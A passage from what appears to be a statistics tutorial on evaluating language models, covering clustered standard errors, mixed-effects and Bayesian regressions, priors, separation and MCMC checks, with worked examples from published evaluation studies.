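The first factor is the variance for independent answers. The second factor, called the design effect, comes from the covariance of ρs² between each answer and the m − 1 others. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 95 independent ones. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is multiplied by the square root of 10.5, so for the refusal rate of 30 percent it rises from 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points.

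Extra runs per prompt help little. Doubling them to 40 raises the effective number of answers from 95 to 98, and no number of runs can raise it above 50/0.5 = 100. Doubling the number of prompts instead raises it to 190.

The correlation can be much lower than 0.5. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by their research proposals, using 1,200 pairwise comparisons in 200 sets of six. The comparisons in a set share the same literature and the same four proposals. Treating each set, rather than each comparison, as the unit of analysis widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27 percent, which corresponds to a within-set correlation of about 0.05 to 0.12. The ranking stayed the same.

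Other tests have much stronger clustering. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated a model's scores on 250 groups of related questions, with 8 to 24 questions in each. Standard errors that ignored the groups were too small by average factors of 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the strength of the correlation within groups. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of agents that operate computer applications, and estimated the uncertainty by recomputing the score on random resamples of the data. When only repeated attempts at the same tasks were resampled, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true score 17 percent of the time. The intervals reached 95 percent coverage only when every level of the data was resampled, including the scenarios.

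These figures all concern the score of a single model. When two models are compared on the same prompts, the difficulty they share cancels out only if the regression includes a deviation for each prompt. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 14 subjects. A regression with a deviation for each subject gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding a deviation for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from comparing the models question by question. Without the question deviations, the same precision would have required about 46 percent more questions. Leaving out a group can therefore make intervals too wide as well as too narrow.

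### The prompts tested and prompts in general

Sometimes a researcher cares only about the specific prompts in a test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions of that kind.

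The same distinction applies to the refusal rate. The variance of a single answer is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and a correlation of 0.5 means that half of this variance is between prompts and half is within them. For these 50 prompts alone, only the within-prompt half contributes to the standard error, which is √(0.105/1,000), or 1.0 percentage point. For prompts in general, the standard error is 4.7 points. The formula for independent answers gives 1.4 points, which is wrong in both cases.

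Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and estimated generalized accuracy with both simple averages and mixed-effects regressions. When the regressions fit the data well, they gave similar estimates to the averages with narrower intervals, but they required more assumptions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which matters to anyone who uses a leaderboard to predict performance on new tasks.

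The regressions also separate the variance between questions from the variance between answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two reasoning tasks on which the models averaged roughly 83 percent. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid, the pattern was reversed. Running each question more times is therefore more useful for "Formal Fallacies", and adding questions is more useful for "Penguins in a Table". In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) similarly separate noise in how AI agents carry out a task from differences between tasks.

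### Partial pooling

A researcher could estimate each prompt's rate from its own answers alone, or estimate a single rate for all prompts. Random effects give a compromise between the two called partial pooling, which is easiest to derive for scores.

Suppose a group has n observations with mean ȳ and residual variance σ². The group's true mean, θ, comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², which acts as the prior for θ. Combining it with the data gives a posterior whose mean weights each source of information by its precision, the inverse of its variance:

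θ̂ = (ȳ × n/σ² + μ × 1/τ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by τ²σ²/n turns this into:

θ̂ = wȳ + (1 − w)μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

The weight w on the group's own data is close to 1 if groups differ a lot or the group has many observations, and close to 0 if groups hardly differ or the group's data are few and noisy.

In the PRISM-X experiment, the standard deviations were about 12 points between participants and 22 for the residuals. For a participant with four ratings, w is therefore 144/(144 + 484/4), or 0.54. If those ratings average 20 points above the overall mean, the participant's estimated generosity is about 11 points above it. With 20 ratings, w would be 0.86 and the estimate 17 points. Pooling also makes the estimate more certain. With four ratings, the posterior standard deviation is √(0.54 × 121), about 8 points, compared with 11 for the participant's own ratings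 alone.

The regression also estimates μ, τ and σ from the data, so the amount of pooling depends on how much the groups differ. In a logistic regression the weights have no such simple formula, but the estimates still move toward the overall mean. The drawback is that estimates for groups that really are unusual move toward it too. If one prompt reliably provokes insults but the researcher has run it only twice, partial pooling will probably understate how often it does so.

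### What partial pooling changes in practice

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package for Bayesian mixed-effects regressions on AI tests, and illustrates them with three cases. Most of the team is at the UK AI Security Institute.

The first case is the overall performance of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It answered 47 percent of the coding questions and 84 percent of the reasoning questions correctly. The average over all answers is about 78 percent, because most of the questions were reasoning questions. The regression treats the two domains as draws from a common distribution and puts overall performance midway between them. Which figure is better depends on what "overall" should mean, and a researcher who wants equal weights can also just average the two percentages. The regression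 adds an interval that allows for the difference between the domains, although two domains provide very little information about how much domains differ in general.

In the second case, the team compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. Both the regression and ordinary t-tests found GPT-4o better on DS-1000, a test of data-science coding, and on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a text. The methods agreed, as expected, because with this many questions per benchmark, the regression gives each benchmark's own data a large weight and pooling changes little.

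Pooling matters more in the third case, which used 165 tasks from the agent benchmark GAIA, with ten attempts per task and model. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed, so the 11,650 attempts provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. This is close to the case of the 50 prompts with identical answers on every run. A regression that drew a separate success probability for each task from a beta distribution predicted the data better than one without this extra variation.

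The same team presented *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The paper compares four methods on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. The first two, simple confidence intervals and a bootstrap that resamples single items, ignore the groups. The third, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains how this works for collections of texts: the bootstrap draws people at random with replacement and keeps all the texts by each person drawn. The fourth method is a Bayesian mixed-effects regression.

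The two methods that ignore groups gave biased estimates, which could make models look significantly different when they are not. The cluster bootstrap accounts for groups, but its estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. The regression's estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data, which is an advantage for expensive agent tests, where data are scarce. But an estimate constrained by a prior and a common mean will move less when data are removed, so stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy. The team that made the comparison also developed one of the methods.

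### Crossed and nested groups

Most tests have more than one kind of group. Two kinds are nested if each group of one kind belongs to a single group of the other, as each conversation belongs to one user. They are crossed if groups of the two kinds combine freely, as when every model answers every prompt. In statistical software, the term for a deviation for each prompt is often (1 | prompt). The terms for crossed prompts and models are then (1 | prompt) + (1 | model), and those for conversations nested in users are (1 | user) + (1 | user:conversation).

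These are the usual candidates:

| Group | What its deviation represents | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | some prompts produce the attribute more often | nested in topics, crossed with models |
| Topic | prompts about one subject produce similar answers | contains several prompts |
| User | some people rate generously or write provocatively | contains conversations, crossed with models |
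| Judge | some judges are stricter | crossed with responses if every judge scores them all |
| Model family | a developer's models share data and methods | contains several models |
| Training run | identical training with another random seed gives a different model | nested in the training method |

Nesting depends on the study design, not on the column names. If every user has conversations numbered 1 to 6, a regression with (1 | conversation) treats all users' first conversations as one group. Writing the label as user:conversation prevents this.

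Variation between training runs is easy to overlook because each run is expensive. If a researcher trains one model with a new method and one without it, then tests both on thousands of questions, the data can show that these two models differ, but not that the method caused the difference, since two runs of the same method might differ as much. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, avoided this problem when they studied whether small language models carry grammatical knowledge from one language to another. They trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of two kinds of training data, four first languages and three degrees of shared vocabulary, 72 models in total.

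Their Bayesian logistic regression included crossed random effects for training run and test item. On the main benchmark, training data that revealed the grammatical rule raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.121, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.092 to 0.150. That is about 3 percentage points for a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy. When the two languages shared no vocabulary, the effect was 0.025 and the interval included zero. Because the regression included run effects, these intervals reflect differences between seeds as well as between test items.

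### Random slopes

The deviations described so far are random intercepts, which raise or lower a group's baseline. A regression with only random intercepts assumes that the effect of interest is the same in every group. A study of dental advice shows how much this assumption can leave out. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) asked four chatbots 26 yes-or-no questions about when to preserve the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. Two operators repeated the questions over three days, with and without an instruction to act as an experienced endodontist, and collected 3,744 answers.

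The team fitted a logistic regression to one rater's evaluations, with a random intercept for each question. The intercepts had a variance of 6.698, or a standard deviation of 2.59 in log-odds. A chatbot that gets a typical question right 95 percent of the time would be right only 59 percent of the time on a question one standard deviation harder. Without the role instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 5.73 times GPT-5's odds of answering the same question correctly, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.90 to 17.30. The odds ratio for their overall accuracy would be only about 2.6, by the usual approximation, because the questions vary so widely in difficulty.

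The regression allows some questions to be harder than others, but it assumes that Gemini's advantage is equally large on all 26. A random slope removes this assumption:

logit(p) = β₀ + u + (β₁ + v)x

Here u is the question's deviation from the average difficulty, and v is its deviation from the average effect of x, which is β₁. The standard deviation of v across questions is ω. The two deviations can be correlated, for example if one chatbot's advantage is larger on hard questions.

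With random slopes, the number of prompts limits how precisely a study can estimate the average effect. If a study has J prompts, their average effect differs from the average over all similar prompts by an error with standard deviation ω/√J, where ω is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. Running each prompt more times makes the estimates for those prompts more precise but does not reduce this error. If ω is 1 and J is 25, the standard error cannot fall below 0.2.

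An example with scores shows what happens if a regression leaves out the slopes. Suppose two models answer the same 25 prompts, their difference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points:

| Runs per prompt and model | Standard error with random slopes | Standard error with intercepts only |
|---|---|---|
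| 10 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Suppose the two models are equally good on average over all similar prompts. Model A might still come out 0.2 points ahead by luck in the choice of the 25 prompts. With 1,000 runs, this difference would be an unremarkable one standard error from zero in the regression with random slopes, but about 11 in the intercept-only regression.

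For the dental questions, the interval implies a standard error of 0.56 for the log odds ratio. If Gemini's advantage varied between questions with a standard deviation of 2, the floor would be 2/√26, or 0.39, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.5 to 22. Gemini would probably still be ahead of GPT-5, but the size of its lead would be even less certain.

### The argument over intercept-only regressions

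Psychologists have long debated this issue because their experiments also collect many responses from a limited number of people. Oberauer (2022), in *The Importance of Random Slopes in Mixed Models for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, ran five simulations to test whether the problem affects Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another. When the data contained random slopes but the regression omitted them, the Bayes factors often gave very strong evidence for an average effect that did not exist. Including the slopes largely removed these false positives.

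Including random slopes also makes strong evidence for real effects less likely. Oberauer therefore recommends first testing whether the data support random slopes, and removing them only if there is clear evidence against them. Researchers whose study is too small to show whether slopes vary would keep the random slopes and accept a wider interval.

Averaging responses before the analysis can hide variation between other groups, such as prompts. *Data aggregation can lead to biased inferences in Bayesian linear mixed models* (2022) shows that Bayes factors for per-person averages overstate the evidence if the test items vary and the analysis ignores this. The paper recommends analyzing the individual trials with the full random-effects structure. So averaging each user's ratings of language-model outputs over all prompts does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

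Researchers who let slopes vary by prompt must still decide what "no effect" means. One null hypothesis allows the effect to vary between prompts but sets its average to exactly zero. A critic can object that positive and negative effects would hardly ever balance so perfectly. The other null hypothesis removes the effect from every prompt. Evidence against it may arise because the models differ on individual prompts, even if neither is better on average. A researcher choosing which model to deploy needs the first null hypothesis, and the second is for testing whether two versions behave identically. Singmann, Kellen and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Statistics in the Service of Science* that statistical models support meaningful inferences when their parameters match possible causes in the world. By that standard, slopes that vary by prompt are a sensible starting point for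 language models, because there is seldom a reason to expect two models to differ by the same amount on every prompt.

A regression needs a random slope for the effect it tests, even if it already has random slopes for other effects. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) examined whether longer reasoning makes answers worse on questions that have no settled answer. Seven language models each answered 45 questions five times at each of five reasoning lengths, giving 7,875 responses. The regression tested an interaction, the difference between the effect of longer reasoning on unsettled questions and on control questions. The posterior probability of a harmful interaction was 1.00, and accuracy on the unsettled questions fell by an estimated 17.3 percentage points.

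The paper's formula lets the general effect of reasoning length vary between models, but not the interaction. Yet Bogdan finds that the harm was decisive in the capable mid-sized and larger models, less certain in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. If the interaction varies between models with standard deviation ω, an estimate of its average for models in general, based on these seven, has a standard error of at least 0.38ω. The formula also has no slopes for questions, although the effect of reasoning length could differ between questions. The result may well hold for most of the tested models, but a probability of 1.00 probably overstates the certainty for other models.

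### When there are only a few groups

A random effect requires an estimate of how much groups differ, and a few groups provide little information about this. Suppose a researcher knows the true average of each model exactly and calculates their standard deviation. The table shows the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation among all similar models, as a multiple of the calculated value:

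| Models in the study | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 31.9 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 21 | 0.77 | 1.4 |

With two or three models, the data can hardly rule out a spread between models several times as large as the one observed. More prompts do not help, since the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of each model. Model families can leave even fewer groups than models. A study of twelve models from three developers may have only three groups for any property that comes from the developer's data or training methods.

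Regressions that find a single best-fitting value for each parameter can fail without an obvious warning. Mandujano Reyes found that, with weakly clustered yes-or-no data, they could estimate the spread between groups as zero. The regression then treats all answers as independent, even though the researcher specified random effects. A Bayesian regression avoids an estimate of exactly zero, but with few groups the estimate depends heavily on the prior for the spread. For example, Luettgau and colleagues had only two models and two domains in their second case, and used a prior that favours spreads of around 0.1 in log-odds or less.

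When a study compares only a few models, treating them as fixed effects and limiting the conclusion to those models is often more honest. The prompts can still be random effects, because there are usually more of them and the specific prompts are not of interest in themselves.

### The groups in the PRISM preference study

In software notation, the random effects that Kyrychenko and colleagues describe for their preference regressions are (1 | user) + (1 | user:conversation) + (1 | model). The language models are crossed with users and conversations. The user intercept allows for generous and harsh raters, and the conversation intercept allows for topics on which all the answers were good or bad. A popular model may also happen to reason more than others, and without the model intercept, its general popularity could appear in the regression as a preference for reasoning. Each model generated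 hundreds of the responses, so partial pooling has little effect on its intercept.

The team tested whether to include model intercepts by comparing expected log predictive density, which sums the logarithms of the probabilities a regression assigns to observations not used to fit it. Including the intercepts raised this measure by 504.9, with a standard error of 30.5. The gain is more than 16 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is a sum over the whole dataset. If each of the 7,960 conversations contributed two to four responses, the gain per response is between 0.016 and 0.032, so the intercepts raised the probability assigned to a typical response by only 2 to 3 percent. The result justifies including the model intercepts, but it does not show that no other random effects were needed.

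In two of the regressions on scores, those for value-guided and controversial conversations, the software could not estimate the conversation intercepts reliably, probably because the study has only about 1.7 conversations of each type per user. When a user has a single conversation, the data cannot separate that user's tendency to give high scores from the quality of the conversation. The team refitted both regressions with only a user intercept and got similar results.

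Neither the article nor its supplement mentions random slopes. If the regressions contain only random intercepts, they assume that the effects of reasoning, compassion and toxicity are the same for all users and models. Analysis 2 contradicts this assumption for users. The coefficient for reasoning and nuance was 0.294 lower among users who thought that AI should reflect their values than among other users, and 0.305 higher among white users than among the rest. Users under 45 disliked toxicity more than older users did, with a difference in coefficients of 0.864. Preferences probably also vary within these broad groups.

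This omission is not very serious for the average preference, because there were 1,394 users. In analysis 1b, the coefficient for reasoning and nuance is 1.217, with a standard error of 0.042. Even if individual preferences for reasoning varied with a standard deviation of 1, the floor on the standard error would be 1/√1,394, or 0.027, and the standard error itself would rise only to about 0.05.

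Variation between the 21 language models could matter far more. People may value reasoning in one model's answers more than in another's, for instance because one model reasons well and the other only sounds as if it does. A standard deviation of 0.3 between models would set a floor of 0.3/√21, or 0.065, which is larger than most of the standard errors in analysis 1b. The next table shows how many standard errors each coefficient lies from zero, as published and with two invented values of ω for the models. It uses the approximation that the squared floor adds to the squared standard error:

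| Attribute | β | As published | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 1.217 | 29 | 16 | 10 |
| Personal story | −0.650 | 15 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Toxicity | −0.659 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Compassion | 0.176 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Curiosity | −0.159 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The preference for reasoning and the dislike of personal stories would hold with either value. The effects of compassion and curiosity are smaller and might not hold for models outside the study, although the paper also marks them as passing its strictest threshold.

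User slopes are more important in analysis 2 itself. A person's age or ethnicity is the same in all of their conversations, so the precision of a comparison between groups of users depends on the number of users, not the number of responses. If preferences for reasoning varied between individuals with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error for the difference associated with wanting AI to reflect one's values would rise from 0.073 to about 0.09, and the difference would be 3.2 standard errors from zero instead of 4.0. Refitting the regressions with slopes for both users and models would replace these rough calculations with estimates from the data.

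## Choosing priors and fitting the model

Before fitting any of these regressions, the researcher has to choose a prior for every coefficient and every between-group standard deviation. Logistic regression makes this harder because the priors are on the log-odds scale, and few people know intuitively what a log-odds of 5 or 10 means.

### What a prior on log-odds implies about rates

Suppose a researcher has no idea how often a model refuses and gives the intercept a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, written Normal(0, 10). This looks open-minded. But log-odds of 10 correspond to a probability of 99.995 percent, so most of the prior lies at extreme rates:

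| Prior for the intercept | Share on rates below 1% or above 99% | Share on rates between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 10) | 65% | 17% |
| Normal(0, 2.5) | 7% | 62% |
| Normal(0, 1.5) | 0.2% | 86% |

A researcher who expresses ignorance with a very wide normal prior on the log-odds of refusal is in fact assuming that the model probably refuses almost never or almost always. Normal(0, 1.5) comes much closer to treating all refusal rates alike. A flat prior on the rate, Beta(1, 1), corresponds to a bell-shaped distribution of log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.81, and puts 2 percent of its probability on rates below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

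If the attribute is known to be rare, the prior can be centred lower. Normal(−3, 1) has a median rate of 4.7 percent and puts 95 percent of its probability between 0.7 and 26 percent, which is reasonable for toxicity in ordinary conversations.

For a fixed effect, a Normal(0, 1) prior puts 95 percent of the probability on odds ratios between 0.14 and 7.1. Normal(0, 10) puts 32 percent on effects that multiply or divide the odds by more than 22,000. The right width depends on the units of the predictor. In the PRISM preference study, one unit is the classifier's whole range from 0 to 1. If one unit were a step of 0.1 instead, every coefficient would be a tenth as large, and the same Normal(0, 1) prior would allow effects ten times as large on the log-odds scale.

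A standard deviation between groups cannot be negative, so a common prior for it is the half-normal, the positive half of a normal distribution. With a typical rate of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1 between prompts, 95 percent of prompts have rates between 0.7 and 27 percent. With a standard deviation of 5, the range is from nearly zero to 99.9 percent. A half-normal prior with scale 1 therefore suits many tests, but not all. Güngör Us and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 2.59 for their dental questions, and this prior gives only a 1 percent chance to values above that.

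### Simulating data before fitting

Priors that each look reasonable can together predict implausible data. A prior predictive check can reveal this. The researcher draws an intercept, an effect and a group standard deviation from their priors, draws a deviation for each prompt, converts the log-odds to probabilities and simulates a full table of responses. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what kind of data the priors predict.

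Suppose a comparison of two models uses Normal(0, 10) priors for both the intercept and the difference between the models. Both models then show the attribute at a rate between 1 and 99 percent on a typical prompt in only 12 percent of the simulated experiments. With Normal(0, 1.5) for the intercept and Normal(0, 1) for the difference, they do so in about 99 percent. The researcher can then ask whether the simulated rates match what is known about such models. The check uses no real responses, so adjusting the priors at this stage does not tune them to the result.

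### A prior with a standard deviation of a million

Kyrychenko and colleagues used a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10⁶, which they describe as very weakly informative. Taken literally, this prior is strange because it gives coefficients between −10 and 10 a probability of about 8 in a million. This implies near-certainty that an attribute such as reasoning multiplies or divides the odds of the highest score by more than 22,000.

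Yet it hardly affects the estimates. If the data alone give an estimate b with standard error e, and the prior is Normal(0, s), the posterior mean is approximately:

b × s²/(s² + e²)

This is the same weighting as in partial pooling, with zero in place of the overall mean. For toxicity in analysis 1a, b is 0.729 and e is 0.285, so a prior with s = 10⁶ changes the estimate by less than one part in ten trillion. Narrower priors would have made a difference to some coefficients:

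| Coefficient in analysis 1a | Standard error | s = 10⁶ | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance, all conversations | 0.090 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, all conversations | 0.285 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Toxicity, value-guided conversations | 0.675 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The two toxicity estimates are almost equal with the published prior, although the second is much less certain. A prior that puts most of its probability on moderate effects pulls the less certain estimate further toward zero. Refitting the model with a prior half as wide and another twice as wide is an easy way to find out which results depend on this choice. Luettgau and colleagues count the choice of prior among the decisions an analyst must make and could make differently.

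So although the prior is odd, it is harmless for the main estimates of the PRISM preference study. It would matter for a Bayes factor against an effect of exactly zero, which depends heavily on the prior's width, or for an attribute that never appears in the data.

### Attributes that never or always occur

If a model gives 200 responses and none is toxic, the likelihood of a toxicity rate p is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. It keeps rising as p falls, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is a rate of zero, or log-odds of minus infinity. The data rule out high rates but cannot distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a billion. Only the prior can do that, and it largely decides the answer:

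| Prior | Posterior median | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) on the rate | 0.34% | 0.01 to 1.8% |
| Normal(0, 1.5) on the log-odds | 0.9% | 0.2 to 2.7% |
| Normal(0, 10) on the log-odds | 0.002% | practically 0 to 0.5% |

With a standard deviation of 10⁶, the median would be log-odds of about −670,000, a rate that a computer can't distinguish from zero. Normal(0, 1.5) errs in the other direction. It gives very little probability to rates below 1 percent, so the estimate is too high for a model that is almost never toxic. A researcher in this position should choose the prior from earlier evidence about similar models and report the raw count of 0 in 200 next to the estimate.

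If none of model A's 200 answers is toxic and twelve of model B's are, the coefficient for model A has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation. Separation would be complete if the predictor divided the outcomes perfectly, with all of model B's answers toxic and none of model A's. The estimate is also infinite when every response from one model has the attribute.

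Language models often give very uniform answers, which can make a regression impossible to fit. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models handle pronouns as people do. After "John infuriated Bill. He ...", people tend to take "he" to be John, and they favor the grammatical subject more when interpreting a given pronoun than when choosing whom to mention next. The team gave each model 541 sentences per task, using several prompt styles. When asked to name one of the two characters, GPT-4o chose the subject so consistently that the team could not fit a regression. Qwen2.5's choices of whom to mention next were also too extreme, and the team analyzed only its interpretation answers from one prompt style.

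A Bayesian regression has a posterior even for completely uniform answers, as long as its priors are proper distributions with a total probability of 1, but the choice of prior can make that posterior very hard to compute. The team used Cauchy priors with a scale of 2.5 for the fixed effects. The heavy tails of this prior give coefficients beyond ±10 a probability of 16 percent, compared with 0.006 percent under Normal(0, 2.5). For large coefficients, the prior density falls only as the inverse square of the coefficient. Under either kind of separation, the likelihood levels off, so the posterior mean can be infinite. A narrower prior would have made the regressions easier to fit, but it would also have largely determined the size of the estimates.

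One regression that the team did fit seems to have the same problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, again asked to name a character, the intercept was 14.61, with a 95 percent credible interval from 9.24 to 23.34. This estimate implies that, for a typical sentence, the model would choose the other character once in 2.2 million answers. Even the lower limit implies once in about 10,000, and a dataset of 1,082 answers is too small to establish such a rate. The cause is probably near-separation, and the size of the intercept reflects the priors and the assumed distribution of sentence effects more than it reflects anything about pronouns.

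Researchers can plan for this by specifying a Bayesian fallback in advance. Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, compared 25 systems that judge whether a customer intends to leave a company. They used maximum likelihood, but specified that they would switch to a Bayesian version with weakly informative priors if a regression failed to converge, for instance because a system made almost no errors. On the 81 hardest test cases, where the right answer depends on which company receives the message, five systems made only one error each. If any of them had made none, its coefficient for these cases would have been infinite.

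### Drawing from the posterior

The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, but to turn this product into probabilities, we must divide it by its total over all possible parameter values. The preference regressions in the PRISM study have 9,375 deviations, one for each of 1,394 users, 7,960 conversations and 21 language models, as well as the coefficients, and no computer can sum the product over a grid with that many dimensions.

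Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the total by comparing only two points at a time. The simplest version works like this for a single refusal rate p, with 6 refusals in 20 answers and a flat prior:

1. Start at any value, such as p = 0.5.
2. Propose another value at random, such as 0.3.
3. Divide the posterior density at the proposed value by the density at the current one. If the ratio is at least 1, move. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
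4. Record the current value and go back to step 2.

The sampler always accepts a proposed move from 0.5 to 0.3, because 0.3 fits the data about five times as well. It accepts the reverse move 19 percent of the time. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, and the recorded values are the posterior draws.

When a model has thousands of parameters, almost every random proposal lands on implausible values. Stan, the program behind the R package brms, therefore uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior like a ball rolling over a landscape. This lets it reach distant but still plausible values in one step.

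Software usually runs several chains from different starting points. It discards the first part of each, the warm-up, during which the chain moves toward plausible parameter values and the program adjusts its step size. Kyrychenko and colleagues ran four chains with 1,000 warm-up steps each. They kept 1,000 draws per chain in analyses 1a and 1b and 3,000 in the other two, for totals of 4,000 and 12,000. These totals are worth checking in any paper. Lam and colleagues describe four chains of 5,000 steps, including 1,000 for warm-up, which should leave 16,000 draws, but they report 12,000.

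### Checking the chains

Chains that start in different places should end up describing the same distribution. The statistic R-hat tests this by comparing the variance between chains with the variance within them. If W is the average variance within a chain, V the variance of the chain means and n the number of draws per chain, the classic version is:

R-hat = √(((n − 1)/n × W + V) / W)

If the chains agree, their means barely differ and R-hat is close to 1. If each chain has a standard deviation of 1 and the chain means have a standard deviation of 0.3, R-hat is about 1.04. This is above the usual modern limit of 1.01, so the chains need to run longer or the model needs to change.

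Successive draws also resemble each other, so 4,000 draws contain less information than 4,000 independent ones. The effective sample size corrects for this, as the design effect does for repeated answers to a prompt. If the correlation between consecutive draws is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the effective sample size is a third of the number of draws, or about 1,300. Software reports one effective sample size for the centre of the distribution and another for its tails.

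Kyrychenko and colleagues report R-hat values of 1 and high effective sample sizes for most of the preference regressions. In the two regressions with unreliable conversation intercepts, every other estimate had an R-hat close to 1 and an effective sample size above the common minimum of 400, so the team could trace the problem to the intercepts.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also warns of divergences, which occur when the simulated path strays from its proper course because the posterior curves too sharply for the step size. Mixed-effects regressions are prone to divergences when τ, the standard deviation between groups, may be close to zero. When τ is that small, all the group deviations must be tiny as well, so the plausible region narrows like a funnel. If the chains cannot enter the neck of the funnel, the draws will overstate how much the groups differ. Smaller steps often help, as does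 writing each deviation as u = τz, where z has a standard normal distribution, because z does not have to shrink when τ does.

Luettgau and colleagues consider these checks the most demanding part of a Bayesian mixed-effects analysis. They point out that a t-test always produces a result but gives no comparable warning signs.

### Why a tail probability needs more draws than a mean

The chance error in a posterior mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size. For toxicity in analysis 1a, 4,000 independent draws would give an error of 0.285/√4,000, or 0.0045, which is less than 1 percent of the estimate of 0.729. For most purposes, 400 independent draws would be enough.

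The published ratio of 141.857 corresponds to 3,972 draws above zero and 28 below, so the estimated probability that this coefficient is negative is 28/4,000, or 0.7 percent. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 28 draws. A count of rare events varies by roughly its square root, here 5.3, which is 19 percent of the count. Another run of the same program on the same data could easily give any probability between 0.4 and 1 percent. Reducing the error to 5 percent of the estimate would take about 400 draws below zero and therefore about 57,000 in total, or more if successive draws are correlated.

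### Checking the model against the data

Good values of R-hat mean that the chains have converged to the posterior of the specified model, but the model itself may still be wrong. In a posterior predictive check, the researcher simulates responses using parameter values from the posterior draws and compares them with the real responses.

The comparison should use a feature of the data that matters and that the regression could get wrong. For analysis 1a, a good choice is the number of winners in each conversation, which is always one in the real data, barring ties. If each of four responses had a 25 percent chance of winning, the regression would simulate exactly one winner in only 42 percent of conversations, none in 32 percent, and two or more in 26 percent. The chains for this regression converged well despite this flaw, but the check would have revealed it. For analysis 1b, simulated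 scores above 100 would show that the regression does not account for the slider's upper limit.

### Variational Bayes

MCMC can take hours or days on large datasets. Instead of sampling, variational Bayes searches a simple family of distributions, chosen by the researcher, for the one closest to the posterior. The most common version, called mean-field, gives each model parameter its own normal distribution and assumes that all the parameters are independent.

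The mean-field approximation treats parameters as independent, which makes their credible intervals too narrow when they are correlated. If two parameters of a normal posterior have a correlation of ρ, the approximation finds the right means but multiplies each standard deviation by √(1 − ρ²). For a correlation of 0.9, the intervals are less than half as wide as they should be. Mixed-effects regressions produce such correlations because raising the intercept by 0.1 and lowering every language model's deviation by 0.1 leaves all predictions unchanged. The data therefore determine only the sum of the intercept and each deviation, not their separate values.

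Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the method to analyse 211,872 judgements by language-model judges, which tend to overrate their own answers. They warn that the standard deviations are "slightly optimistic" and the intervals approximate. Five of the 13 interactions between self-judging and features of the scoring criteria have 95 percent intervals that exclude zero, but three of those intervals would include zero if they were 20 percent wider. One of the three is for the largest interaction, which has an estimated odds ratio of 6.5.

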